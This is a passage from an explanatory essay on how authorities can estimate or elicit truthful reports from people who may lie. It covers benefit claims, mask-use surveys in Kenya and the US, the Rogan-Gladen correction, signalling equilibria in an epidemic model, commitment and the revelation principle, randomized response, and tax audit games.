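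Grant applicants might well be less honest than the participants in these experiments, because a grant is worth much more than a die roll. The pooled studies offered between a few cents and 50 dollars for a lie, nothing close to a year's rent. Within that range the amount hardly mattered: an extra dollar moved the average score by no more than 0.005 in either direction. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, however, mention a study by Kajackaite and Gneezy in which higher payments led to more cheating. Abeler and colleagues infer from the pooled studies that still higher stakes are unlikely to make everybody claim the maximum. That seems right, but the office's form stops working once 29 percent of those who aren't entitled lie.

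The participants are less of a concern. At least half were students, but the rest included representative national samples, children, bankers and nuns. A participant's country adds only modestly to what the other variables explain.

Selection may matter more. Abeler and colleagues left out any experiment that people could choose to join after learning its rules. But people decide whether to apply for a benefit when they already know what a false claim would get them. Those who mind lying least are the most likely to apply without being entitled, so applicants may be less honest than the population the benefits office serves.

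Lying about a die may also not be like lying about one's own need. Nobody deserves a 5, but a claimant who just misses the conditions may feel she ought to have the grant, and so could find the lie easier to justify. Who bears the loss seems to make little difference, though. In almost a dozen of the pooled studies the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter, and people behaved much the same.

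Abeler and colleagues cite six studies in which behaviour in the task correlates well with cheating outside the laboratory, as evidence that the task measures something real. In one of these, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval found that cheating in the laboratory predicts fraud on public transport. Gächter and Schulz, who ran the die task in 23 countries, compared honesty with how common rule-breaking is in each society. Such correlations help predict which people or countries will cheat more, but an authority would still have to check some claims to estimate how many claimants would lie on a particular form.

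## Many reports at once: a health authority as the example

The claims office had to decide about each claimant, and it knew beforehand what share were entitled. A health authority often has to find out what share of people are doing something. During an epidemic, for example, it has to know how many people wear masks, though it may not matter whether a particular person does.

### One equation with two unknowns

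Let x now be the share of people who comply with a rule, and a the share of the others who claim to. (Both letters stood for other things in earlier sections.) If everybody who complies says so, the share who claim to comply is

s = x + a(1 − x).

A survey measures s, but many combinations of x and a give the same s. Suppose 88 percent of people say they wear masks.

| Share of non-users who claim to wear a mask (a) | True share of users (x) |
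|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 88% | 0 |

The survey alone shows only that no more than 88 percent wear masks. A larger sample would measure s more precisely but would give no more information about x.

If the authority learns a from some other source, it can solve the equation:

x = (s − a)/(1 − a).

Epidemiologists use a more general version, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to correct for errors in medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains when it works. If a share d of the people who comply deny it, the denominator becomes 1 − a − d. The formula fails when this is zero, because compliers and non-compliers are then equally likely to claim compliance. This is pooling, and the reports then contain no information that a correction could recover.

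Reports that are nearly pooled are almost as bad. If a is exactly 0.85, a survey of 1,000 people gives s with a standard error of about 1 percentage point, but the standard error of x is about 7 points. The authority also has to estimate a, usually by checking some people's true status. In Edwards and colleagues' example of a rapid HIV test, the correction lowers the estimated infection rate from 5.3 to 2.4 percent. The false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, and the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the rate.

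An authority that can't measure *a* may still be able to put bounds on it. For instance, if the authority is sure that no more than half of non-users lie, it can conclude that at least 76 percent of people in the example wear masks. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, derive bounds from two other kinds of evidence.

The authority can learn about actual behaviour from something that changes it without changing how often people misreport it. Suppose the authority gives free masks to some villages chosen at random, and 88 percent of people there say they wear masks, compared with 80 percent elsewhere. The share of non-wearers who say they wear masks, a, can't exceed 80 percent in the other villages and is assumed to be the same everywhere, so at least 40 percent of people in the villages with free masks must wear them.

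The other is something that changes reporting without changing behaviour, such as the interview method. If 88 percent of people say by email that they wear masks but only 60 percent say so in person, the true share can't be above 60 percent.

Strategic reporting may violate an assumption of the first method. In the urn experiments, people lied more when good outcomes were common, possibly because a false claim then looked less suspicious. If free masks make mask wearing more common, they may also make non-users more willing to say they wear masks.

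### Masks in Kenya

Kenya made masks compulsory in April 2020. *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya* (Jakubowski, Egger and colleagues, 2021) compared what people in one rural area said about wearing masks with what observers saw. In phone interviews, 1,960 people said they always wore a mask on 75.9 percent of their recent outings, sometimes on 11.7 percent and never on 12.4 percent. Observers in 71 villages and 10 markets watched 9,533 people and saw no mask on 89.6 percent of them. Only 4.7 percent wore one correctly, and the other 5.7 percent had one but were not wearing it correctly.

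If we count anybody with a visible mask as a user, x is 0.104 and s is 0.876, so

a = (0.876 − 0.104)/(1 − 0.104) ≈ 0.86.

About 86 percent of non-users therefore claimed to wear masks, or 87 percent if only people who wore a mask correctly count as users. The comparable figure in the pooled die-rolling experiments was about 23 percent.

This calculation assumes that nobody who wore a mask denied it and that the two samples represent the same population. The phone sample had more women, but men and women gave similar answers and behaved similarly in public. The calculation also assumes that behaviour didn't change between the interviews, which ran from June to early September, and the observations, which began at the end of August. A fall in mask wearing over the summer would account for part of the gap.

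People who sometimes wear a mask could also truthfully say so and still be seen without one, but this can't explain most of the gap. People who always wear a mask would have been wearing one when observers saw them, so they made up at most 10.4 percent of the population. Since 75.9 percent of the answers were "always", at least 73 percent of the people who didn't always wear a mask must have claimed that they did.

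Some of them may have misremembered, and others may have feared getting into trouble. Kenya had harsh fines for not wearing a mask, and the survey wasn't anonymous, as *Mask wearing in community settings reduces SARS-CoV-2 transmission* points out. *Evaluation of a national program to distribute free face masks in Uganda* found a similar gap. Even after the programme, observers saw only 1.1 percent of people wearing a mask correctly, while most people in the phone survey said they always or sometimes wore one in public.

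The Kenyan figure of 86 percent varied even within the study, so it is not a reliable way to correct other surveys.

| Place | Said they never wore a mask | Seen without a mask | Implied share of non-users who claimed to wear one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 16.3% | 94.0% | 83% |
| Public transport | 11.7% | 75.2% | 84% |
| Markets | 1.8% | 81.7% | 98% |

Suppose an authority had observed people only in the villages and used the 83 percent figure to correct the reports about markets. It would have concluded that 90 percent of people at markets wore masks, when observers saw masks on only 18 percent. When most non-users misreport, a modest error in *a* can make the corrected figure useless.

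### Borrowing a correction

Taube, Susswein and Bansal (2023), in *Spatiotemporal Trends in Self-Reported Mask-Wearing Behavior in the United States*, corrected more than 8 million answers about mask-wearing from a survey that ran on Facebook. They had no official records of mask-wearing to check the answers against, but the survey also asked about vaccination, which is officially recorded. They compared the vaccination answers with official counts in each county, then assumed that answers about masks were biased to the same degree.

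The correction works on odds. If 70 percent of respondents in a county say they are vaccinated and records show that 50 percent of residents are, the survey overstates the odds by a factor of 2.33. If 90 percent say they wear masks, the reported odds are 9 to 1, and dividing by 2.33 gives 3.9 to 1, or 79 percent.

This corrects for false answers and for the kind of people who choose to answer, as long as both affect the two questions equally, which they may not. Su, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology*, put misreporting at 5 to 15 percent for vaccination and 40 to 80 percent for masks. If the gap is close to that large, the vaccination records would correct for only a small part of the false claims about masks.

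Taube and colleagues checked their results against another question, which asked respondents how many people around them wore masks. Respondents have less reason to flatter their neighbours than themselves. The two estimates differed by no more than 6 percentage points, which supports the correction, although both depend on the same survey. But Taube and colleagues mention a university campus where people reported their own mask wearing more accurately than other people's.

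Researchers can also ask people whether they have misreported. For *Misrepresentation and Nonadherence Regarding COVID-19 Public Health Measures*, Levy, Thorpe and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,733 American adults online in December 2021. They found that 41.6 percent admitted to at least one of nine behaviours, though the list included breaking quarantine and avoiding tests as well as giving false information. The most common was overstating one's precautions, at 24.3 percent. Among people who had or thought they had COVID-19, 20.4 percent had kept quiet about it when a clinic screened them at the door.

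These figures can't be used as the value of *a* in the equation, because they cover anything a person said to anyone during the pandemic and the sample wasn't representative. People who lie about their health may also lie in the survey about having lied, so Levy and colleagues think their figures are probably too low.

The survey casts doubt on the assumption that only non-compliers misreport. About 11 percent of vaccinated respondents had told somebody that they weren't vaccinated, compared with about 8 percent of unvaccinated respondents who had claimed to be. Which answer people prefer depends on who is asking. Mondal and Wang mention the same pattern in surveys about food stamps, where 23 to 50 percent of recipients, depending on the survey, don't report receiving them.

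### Why a larger sample may be less honest

In the two-need game, a person with a small bias told the truth because a false claim would have brought her too much aid. A large survey removes that deterrent. Suppose n people each have a need of 0 or 1, and the authority sets a single level of aid for all of them, equal to the average need they report. Everybody wants the level to be b above the true average. If the others are honest, someone with need 0 who claims need 1 raises the level by 1/n. She prefers to be honest only if

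b² ≤ (1/n − b)², which simplifies to b ≤ 1/(2n).

The limit is 1/2 for one person, as before, but 0.0005 for a thousand people, so in that case almost any bias makes her exaggerate.

More general models give similar results. Morgan and Stocken (2008) show in *Information Aggregation in Polls* that full honesty can be an equilibrium in a small poll but not in a large one. In large polls, people with moderate views may answer truthfully while those with extreme views don't, so the usual averages and margins of error are wrong. In some of these equilibria, the authority can still recover the truth if it allows for the exaggeration. In Kawamura's model, from *Eliciting information from a large population* (2013), the authority can't recover the truth even with an unlimited sample, and it may learn more by asking fewer people. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) finds that when there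 are many senders, each message must convey almost no information.

An authority that could bind itself to a rule might restore some of the deterrent. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) studies a large group of people who all favour a project more than the authority does and each know a different small part of its value. The authority's best rule is to accept the project if the reports add up to a fairly high value and reject it if they add up to a low or an extremely high one. Somebody who exaggerates then risks pushing the total over the upper limit, but the authority also rejects some of the best projects.

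However, the gain from exaggerating also shrinks as the sample grows. With b = 0.4 and a thousand people, a false claim improves the individual's payoff by only 0.0008, so even a slight dislike of lying would keep her honest. A wish to influence policy is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in Kenya. Fear of a fine or of the interviewer's opinion depends on the person's own answer, so it is just as strong in a survey of millions.

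### An epidemic with strategic reports

Su and colleagues combine a game of this kind with a model of an epidemic. Each individual is either vaccinated or not and either wears masks or doesn't, which gives four types and four corresponding reports. People can falsely claim to comply but never falsely deny it, and 30 percent of the population don't respond.

In the model, an individual gains 1 from falsely claiming to be vaccinated and 0.5 from falsely claiming to wear a mask. The gain might come from getting access to a workplace or avoiding a penalty. The model multiplies these gains by e^(−R/2), where R is the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. A high R makes lying less rewarding because a severe epidemic closes the places a false claim would have given access to.

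Individuals also benefit from being understood. Their payoff includes w times the probability that the authority assigns to their true type, where w is 0.2. This works rather like a lying cost, since a false claim usually misleads the authority.

The authority can't check any individual's report, but it sees how many people are in hospital, which in the model is a fixed share of those who are ill. The authority compares this number with the one its epidemic model predicts from the reports. If the two differ by too much, it adjusts its recommendations on vaccination and masks.

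Its belief about an individual combines both kinds of evidence:

μ(t|m) ∝ σ(m|t) p(t) e^(−cD(t)).

The first two factors are Bayes' rule as before. D(t) measures how badly the hospital numbers fit type t, and c is the weight the authority gives to this evidence. Leaving out the hospital numbers for now, suppose that half of the people who comply with only one rule, and everyone who complies with neither, claim to comply with both, as the paper assumes for partial pooling.

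| True behaviour | Share of population | Posterior after "vaccinated and masked": separating | Partial pooling | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated and masked | 40% | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Vaccinated only | 30% | 0 | 19% | 30% |
| Masked only | 10% | 0 | 6% | 10% |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 25% | 20% |

The authority can use hospital numbers to update these beliefs even under pooling. Suppose the numbers fit the "neither" type best, so that the last factor is 1 for that type and 1/2 for the other three. The posterior for "neither" then rises from 20 to 33 percent for everyone who sent the same report. The authority can therefore learn from an aggregate check that many people are lying, but it can't identify them.

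To calculate any of these posteriors, the authority needs the shares in the second column, which it wanted to learn from the survey. In practice it would have to estimate them from the hospital numbers. That is hard to do from one count a week, because the count depends on the combined effect of vaccination and masks, as well as on how infectious the disease is and how many patients need a hospital bed.

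The paper's appendix is also inconsistent about how far the authority believes the reports. It has the authority calculate posteriors by Bayes' rule but estimate the vaccination rate by counting every claim as true. In the partial pooling example, 95 percent of people claim to be vaccinated and 70 percent are. The Bayesian posteriors, averaged over all the reports, must give exactly 70 percent. The appendix argues that lying makes the epidemic worse because the authority overestimates compliance and does too little, but an authority that used its own posteriors wouldn't overestimate compliance.

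### What the theorems establish

The theorem on pooling assumes that all non-compliers strictly prefer to lie and concludes that they all lie. According to the theorem on separation, the game has a separating equilibrium if everyone who responds is truthful. This assumes what it should prove, since honesty is an equilibrium only if nobody would gain by lying.

That is easy to check. Suppose everybody else is honest, and a vaccinated person who doesn't wear masks claims that she does. She gains 0.5e^(−R/2), and she loses w because the authority misunderstands her. She is honest only if

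w ≥ 0.5e^(−R/2).

With w = 0.2, this requires R to be at least 1.83. An unvaccinated person gains twice as much by lying, so R would have to be at least 3.22. With the paper's values, R is about 2.9 when nobody takes precautions, so separation is never an equilibrium.

The appendix has a stronger result, that separation can't be an equilibrium if a false claim about masks brings any gain. But in its formula, a liar gets the full benefit of being understood, as if she had told the truth. She therefore loses nothing by lying, so any gain is enough to make lying worthwhile.

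This conclusion also conflicts with the paper's theorem on partial pooling, under which some people lie and others don't only if w is between two limits. According to the theorem, everybody is honest above the upper limit, but the appendix has just ruled that out. The algebra behind the upper limit produces a second lower limit, which the next step turns into an upper one. By the paper's own approximation for the share who lie, a larger w reduces lying but never ends it.

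The proof is faulty, but the intuition is right, since a large enough w does make people honest in the corrected calculation. However, there may be more than one equilibrium. When many people lie, the authority partly expects it and understands liars better, so they lose less by lying. In the table's population, with R fixed and a gain of between 0.14 and 0.2 from a false claim about masks, vaccinated people who don't wear masks would be honest if everyone else were, and would lie if everyone else did.

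A more basic question is why an individual would care about being understood. Su and colleagues argue that misleading the authority leads to more infections and closures, which hurt everybody. But one false report among 10,000 hardly affects policy. They treat the population as a single representative sender, which assumes away the difference between what is good for everyone and what is good for each person reporting. The appendix is also inconsistent about this, dividing w by the population size in its condition for pooling but not in its condition for partial pooling. If w is divided by 10,000, almost any gain is enough to make people lie.

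### What the simulations show

Su and colleagues simulated 10,000 people over 26 weeks, with 100 runs for each setting. The table gives the week in which R first fell below 1.

| Pattern of reporting | Low initial compliance | Higher initial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Separating | week 17 | week 5 |
| Partial pooling | week 24 | week 9 |
| Pooling | not within 26 weeks | week 18 |
| No reports and no recommendations | not within 26 weeks | not within 26 weeks |

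The program imposes one of the three reporting patterns and generates reports to match, rather than letting the simulated individuals choose how to report. The results therefore show how well the authority would do under each pattern, but not which pattern to expect. Lying would become more attractive as the authority succeeded. When R falls from 2.9 to 1, the gain from a false claim about masks rises from 0.12 to 0.30, well above the 0.2 that the individual loses by being misunderstood.

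The paper also finds that changing the rewards for lying has little effect on the epidemic. This follows largely from the design, because the program fixes who lies, so a bigger reward can't make an honest population dishonest.

There is another reason to be cautious about the exact weeks. In the model, masks protect only unvaccinated people, and the vaccine prevents 45 percent of infections, so R should be about 0.55 × 2.9 = 1.6 once nearly everyone is vaccinated. The paper's formula gives that value at both starting vaccination rates, however many people wear masks. With the listed values, the formula therefore can't produce the reported drops in R to below 1.

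The ranking is more believable than the dates. With higher initial compliance, the authority controlled the epidemic 13 weeks sooner under honest reporting than under pooling. Some of the delay under pooling may come from false reports misleading the authority, which begins each week by adding up the claims. An authority that ignored the reports and watched only the hospitals might do better than the pooling result suggests. The paper doesn't test this. It compares the authority's policy with one that varies at random, ignoring both the hospital numbers and the reports. Under partial pooling with low initial compliance, the share of the population in hospital peaked at 0.37 percent with the authority's policy and 0.58 percent with the random one.

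The simulations show that an authority can control an epidemic even when it learns nothing about individuals from their reports, provided that it sees the consequences of their behaviour and keeps adjusting. Honest reports save time, because infections take a while to show up in hospitals. Missing reports delay control for the same reason. When Su and colleagues increased the share of people who didn't respond, control came nearly 7 weeks later under separation but only 3 weeks later under pooling, where the missing reports would have contained little information.

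Su and colleagues also tested the method on American vaccination and hospital records with artificial misreporting added. Compared with the best alternative, their method cut the error in estimated vaccination by 72 percent when misreporting depended on risk, 34 percent when it persisted over time and 21 percent when it was coordinated. When the errors were random, it did about as well as simpler methods. But when the bias drifted over time, methods that treated the reports as true did better. We would expect such drift in this game, since the reward for lying changes as the epidemic grows or recedes.

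## What the authority can change: binding rules, noise and occasional checks

In every game so far, the authority has read the reports and then done whatever suited it best. Individuals foresee this when they decide what to report, so the authority can end up worse off than if it had committed in advance to a rule for responding to reports.

### A promise to refuse

In the earlier claims office example, 300 of every thousand claimants are entitled, a grant is worth 10 to a non-entitled claimant, and lying lowers her payoff by 4. When the office decides after reading the forms, 200 non-entitled claimants lie, the office grants 40 percent of the 500 claims, and it loses 0.6 per claimant.

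Suppose instead that the office commits, before any form arrives, to grant slightly less than 40 percent of the claims marked "entitled", chosen at random, and to refuse everybody else. A liar now gains slightly less than 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average and loses 4 by lying, so nobody lies. The office receives 300 forms, all true, and grants about 120 of them. Its only mistakes are the 180 wrongful refusals, each a loss of 2, which average 0.36 per claimant.

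This hardly hurts anybody, because entitled claimants have almost the same chance of a grant as before and the non-entitled gained nothing on average from lying. The office gains because it no longer gives 80 grants to liars.

But the office has to refuse 180 people it knows are entitled. Once the forms are in, those refusals no longer deter anyone, and each one leaves the office 2 worse off. If the office could still change its mind, it would grant all 300 claims. If claimants expected that, they would lie, because lying for a guaranteed grant would leave them 6 better off, and the office would soon face 200 liars again.

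| Cost of lying c | Loss per claimant if the office is free to choose | Share of claims a bound office grants | Loss per claimant if the office is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A bound office benefits from every increase in the cost of lying, while a free one benefits only when the cost reaches 10.

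A limited budget can have the same effect as a promise. If the office can fund only 119 grants and draws lots among the claims, nobody's chance can exceed 119 in 300, or just under 40 percent. So nobody lies, even if the office would very much like to help all 300.

When 70 percent of claimants are entitled, the best rule is generous instead of strict. The office promises to grant every claim marked "entitled" and slightly more than 60 percent of those marked "not entitled". Lying brings a claimant who isn't entitled 10 − 4 = 6, and honesty brings slightly more, so people are honest. The office knowingly makes about 180 wrongful grants per thousand claimants and loses about 0.54 per claimant, compared with 0.9 when it grants every claim. Such a rule would be hard to defend in public, since it gives money to people who have said they don't qualify.

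If people lose nothing by lying, no promise from the authority helps. As before, people will keep reporting honestly only if both boxes give the same chance of a grant, and when 30 percent of people are entitled, the best equal chance is zero.

### The revelation principle

According to a theorem called the *revelation principle*, whatever an authority can bring about with some binding rule and some set of reports, it can also bring about with a rule that simply asks individuals for their type and gives them no reason to lie. So there is no need to search through all the longer forms, several rounds of questions and more unusual rules that the office could try.

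The proof starts with any form and any binding rule for responding to it. Under that rule, each type chooses what to write. The authority can replace the form with a single question, "what is your type?", and commit to responding to each answer as the old rule responded to what that type wrote. Anyone who lies about her type then gets the response to a report that she could have sent under the old rule but chose not to, so she has no reason to lie.

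The proof depends on the authority's promise. Under the old form, the authority may have been unsure who it was dealing with. When someone answers the new question honestly, the authority knows exactly who they are, but it must still respond as if it didn't.

The proof also assumes that the report itself doesn't affect a person's payoff. If lying lowers her payoff, a rule that leads people to exaggerate can do better than one that keeps them honest. With the inflated figures in Kartik's model, for example, the authority can give each person exactly what she needs as long as the form allows high enough figures. No rule that keeps people honest can do that when small lies barely lower the payoff. In the claims office, though, no rule that uses the two boxes does better than the ones above.

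Commitment helps more when individuals can get too much of what they want. In the two-need game, honest reporting broke down if the bias b was above 1/2. Let b be 0.6, so that someone with need 0 wants aid of 0.6, and suppose the authority can bind itself to give a₀ after "my need is 0" and a₁ after "my need is 1". She is honest if a₀ is at least as close to 0.6 as a₁ is, which requires a₀ + a₁ to be at least 1.2. With 30 percent of individuals at need 1, the authority's loss is

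0.7a₀² + 0.3(a₁ − 1)²,

and the best pair that keeps people honest is a₀ = 0.06 and a₁ = 1.14. The loss is then 0.0084, compared with 0.21 under babbling. The authority overpays everyone slightly, and it overpays those with need 1 by more, so that their aid is too much for anybody else to want. Afterwards it would like to cut 1.14 to 1, and if people expected that, those with need 0 would overclaim again.

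Letting claimants choose their own aid is a promise of the same kind. If need can be anything from 0 to 1 and the bias is 0.05, capping the aid they can choose at 0.95 lowers the authority's expected loss slightly further, from 0.0025 to about 0.0023.

Most authorities can bind themselves only partly. A ministry can write this year's rules into law, for example, but it cannot fix how every official will use discretion or what rules the next government will set. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, show that an authority dealing with one individual can still do as well as possible by asking for her type directly. Telling the truth is still among her best answers, but she may not always do so.

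The training programmes example fits this description, with no commitment by the authority. People suited to programme 1 do equally well by saying so or by asking for programme 2, so truth is one of their best answers, but a third of them lie. In the working-paper version, *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, Bester and Strausz add that the result doesn't extend to cases with several individuals.

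### Reports that the authority remembers

An authority that keeps all its promises within a year may still use what it learns that year in the next. Suppose a benefit is worth 10 a year, and the office offers a single payment of 12 to anyone who admits she no longer qualifies. If the benefit has one year left, she gains 2 by admitting it. If it has two years left, admitting it in the first year also loses her the second year's benefit, and the office won't pay for the same fact twice. She therefore compares 12 with 20 and keeps quiet.

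Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. The name comes from planned economies, where a factory manager who beat a target could expect a higher one the next year and so had a reason to hide what the factory could do. In the benefit example, the office would have to offer more than 20 for an admission when two years remain, and more than 100 when ten remain. If it could promise to disregard her answer after each year, it could get the same admission for slightly more than 10 a year, but it would then be paying her every year for a fact it already knew.

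Repeated reports can also help, because they let the authority limit how often someone makes a claim. Suppose an individual reports on ten months at once. Each month is bad with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and help is worth 10 to her in a bad month and 6 in an ordinary one. She would call every month bad if each report stood alone, but if the form lets her name exactly three, she does best to name bad months before ordinary ones.

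In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein require each person's reports to match the frequencies that the authority expects from honest people. As the number of independent decisions grows, the share of reports on which people have to lie to match those frequencies shrinks towards zero.

The quota still causes some errors with ten months. Someone with five bad months has to call two of them ordinary, and someone with one bad month has to call two ordinary months bad. On average, 1.1 of the ten reports are false. With a hundred months, the average is about 3.6, a much smaller share.

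A quota requires less commitment from the authority than a promise to refuse known cases. About 81 percent of the months that people name are bad, compared with only 8 percent of the others. An office with the threshold of 0.6 is therefore willing to help in the named months and refuse in the rest. It only has to commit to refusing a fourth claim.

This works because the individual values help more when she needs it more. If help were worth the same every month, she would have no reason to name the bad ones, as with people who rank their needs under transparent motives. The quota must also suit the person. Someone with a chronic illness may have ten bad months out of ten, and the office would mistake her honest report for exaggeration. A quota on a population's total claims would not have the same effect, since it doesn't make any one person choose between her own claims.

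### Answering by lot

People also hide facts because they fear what others will think or do. *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* quotes Stanley Warner's reasons for evasive answers, which include "a reluctance to confide secrets to strangers". The authority can promise confidentiality, but people may not trust the promise. In 1965 Warner proposed a way round this, called randomized response. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, explain that respondents use a device such as a coin, whose result the interviewer can't see, to add noise that conceals what each answer means.

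In Warner's version, a spinner selects one of two statements. With probability z it selects "I broke the rule", and otherwise "I did not break the rule". The respondent says only whether the selected statement is true of her. If a share x of people broke the rule and everybody answers honestly, the share who say "yes" is

y = zx + (1 − z)(1 − x).

The first term counts people who broke the rule and got the first statement, and the second counts people who kept it and got the other one. Solving for x gives Warner's estimator,

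x = (y − (1 − z)) / (2z − 1),

which works for any z except 1/2. Suppose z is 0.75 and 35 percent say "yes". Then x is (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5, or 20 percent.

The interviewer learns much less about each person. A "yes" raises the probability that the respondent broke the rule from 0.20 to 0.15/0.35, or 0.43, and a "no" lowers it to 0.05/0.65, or 0.08. The survey's estimate is also less precise. With 1,000 respondents, its standard error is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for honest answers to a direct question. Matching that precision would take about 5,700 respondents.

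The protection can make honesty worthwhile. Suppose each respondent loses 10 times the probability that the interviewer assigns to her having broken the rule, and loses another 5 if she lies. If the interviewer asked directly, a rule-breaker would lose 10 by admitting it and at most 7 by denying it, even if all rule-breakers denied it and the interviewer allowed for that. They would therefore all deny it. With the spinner, if others are honest, a rule-breaker loses 4.3 by answering "yes" and 0.8 + 5 = 5.8 by falsely answering "no", so she tells the truth.

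### When noise backfires

Warner's method also gives innocent people a reason to lie, which a direct question doesn't. A quarter of the people who kept the rule get the statement "I did not break the rule" and should say "yes", although this makes them look guilty. These people make up 20 percent of all respondents, more than the 15 percent who should say "yes" because they broke the rule.

| Innocent people who should say "yes" but say "no" | Share of all answers that are "yes" | Warner's estimate (truth: 20%) |
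|---|---|---|
| none | 35% | 20% |
| a quarter | 30% | 10% |
| half | 25% | 0% |
| all | 15% | −20% |

Their caution also makes matters worse for the others, because as innocent people stop saying "yes", the answer becomes stronger evidence of guilt. With the costs above, once more than about 43 percent of them say "no", everybody else who should say "yes" would rather lie too. There is also an equilibrium in which all respondents say "no" whatever the spinner shows. It lasts as long as the interviewer would put the probability of guilt above 0.7 after an unexpected "yes".

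Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, give the first complete analysis of randomised response as a game and find many equilibria besides the truthful ones. In their laboratory experiment, randomised response increased truth-telling, even where a truthful answer made the respondent look worse. In a supplement, they warn that a researcher who assumes the noise makes people honest can misread the results if respondents are playing another equilibrium.

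This seems to happen in surveys. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments. In most of them, the method produced lower estimates of sensitive behaviour than a direct question did. In several, the estimates were negative, which can happen only by sampling chance if people follow the instructions. Respondents worried that others would take an innocent answer as an admission. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable or was merely presented that way. A small change to the procedure, meant to ease respondents' worry, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

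The two sets of findings are compatible. In the laboratory game, a truthful answer often remained the better choice despite the suspicion it caused. A survey respondent has to guess how a stranger will read her "yes", and may not work out that most people who say it are innocent. The choice of method should therefore depend on who has more reason to lie. If nearly everybody guilty would deny the behaviour when asked directly, some false denials by the innocent may be acceptable, but researchers can't tell from the estimate alone. Blair and colleagues found surprisingly few applications of the technique after half a century of methodological work on it.

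Randomised response is also of no use to the claims office, which has to decide about each person.

### How many lies a check must catch

So far the authority has had no way to find out the truth about an individual, but many authorities can if they are willing to pay for checks. Tax agencies, for example, rely on people's reports of their income and audit a fraction of the returns.

Suppose a successful lie gains the individual G, an audit always uncovers it, and a liar who is caught gains nothing and pays a fine F. If the agency audits a share r of the returns that could be false, lying doesn't pay when

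(1 − r)G − rF ≤ 0, which gives r ≥ G/(G + F).

If the fine equals the gain, the agency must audit half of these returns. A fine of three times the gain reduces that to a quarter, and a fine of nine times the gain reduces it to a tenth. Taken to its limit, the formula implies enormous fines and hardly any audits. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, repeat someone's joke that this policy amounts to "hanging with probability zero". They treat fines as fixed instead, since legislatures set them under legal and moral limits.

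### Audits that have to pay for themselves

The formula gives the audit rate that would deter lying, but an agency may not want to carry out that many audits. Graetz and colleagues compare this rate with what an agency would do if it decided after reading the returns and wanted to maximize revenue net of its costs.

In an example of their model, 300 of every 1,000 taxpayers have a high income and owe 10 more than the rest. The fine is 10 and an audit costs 2.5. People with low incomes report them truthfully, and the agency has no reason to audit anyone who reports a high income.

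If everybody were honest, an audit would never bring in anything, so the agency would stop auditing and people with high incomes would gain by lying. An audit costs 2.5 and brings in 10 in tax and 10 in fines if it catches a liar, so audits are worthwhile only if at least one in eight low returns is false. In equilibrium exactly one in eight is false, or 100 out of 800. The agency audits half of the low returns, which keeps people with high incomes indifferent between lying and honesty.

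| | High earners who lie | Audits | Net income from audits | High earners' extra tax and net income from audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency decides after reading returns | 100 of 300 | 400 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Agency bound to audit slightly over half of low returns | 0 | about 350 | −875 | 2,125 |

A bound agency collects more, even though its audits never find anything and each one loses money. These losses would create constant pressure to cut the audits, so Graetz and colleagues regard announced audit rates as "empty threats" unless something forces the agency to keep to them. Their reasoning assumes that the agency's goal is net revenue, and they accept that other assumptions might be as reasonable. An agency that cared about honesty for its own sake might keep running audits that lose money.

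The number of liars in this equilibrium depends on what makes an audit worthwhile to the agency, which leads to some odd results.

| Change from the example | High earners who lie | Share of low returns audited |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 50% |
| Fine rises from 10 to 30 | 47 | 25% |
| Fine rises to 30, but the agency gets no credit for fines | 233 | 25% |
| Extra tax on high incomes rises from 10 to 15 | 78 | 60% |
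| An audit costs 5 instead of 2.5 | 233 | 50% |

Higher fines reduce lying only because the agency collects them, which lets audits pay for themselves when fewer people lie. If the fines went elsewhere, 233 people would lie whether the fine was 10 or 30, and a higher fine would only let the agency audit less. Similarly, in the claims office, a higher cost of lying changed how many claims the office granted but not how many people lied. Graetz and colleagues point out that a higher tax on high incomes reduces evasion, because each audit then recovers more. If an audit cost more than 6, it wouldn't pay even if all 300 lied, so they would all lie and the agency would never audit.

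The model includes people who report honestly without weighing the odds. In the mid-1980s the head of the American tax agency believed that their share was falling, perhaps quickly. According to *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor* (1983), such a fall needn't change the total amount of evasion, just as a moderate share of people who never lie made no difference in the claims office. Of the 300 high earners, 100 lie whether half of the 300 are honest by habit or none are. This holds only while the agency can audit as much as it likes and at least 100 high earners are willing to lie.

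### Discounts and bluffs

An authority can save on checks by charging less to people who own up. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Audits as Signals*, illustrate this with a violation that carries a fine of $1,000 and has a 10 percent chance of discovery. The expected fine is $100, so if the authority charges $99 to anyone who reports herself, a risk-neutral violator will do so. Breaking the rule costs practically the same as before, and the authority no longer has to look for the people who have come forward. (It still has to look for the others, or the 10 percent would fall.)

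These calculations assume that people know how good the checks are, but Kotowski and colleagues think people often don't. Somebody with money in a foreign account can't tell what the bank has told the tax agency, and a suspect may not know what evidence the police have.

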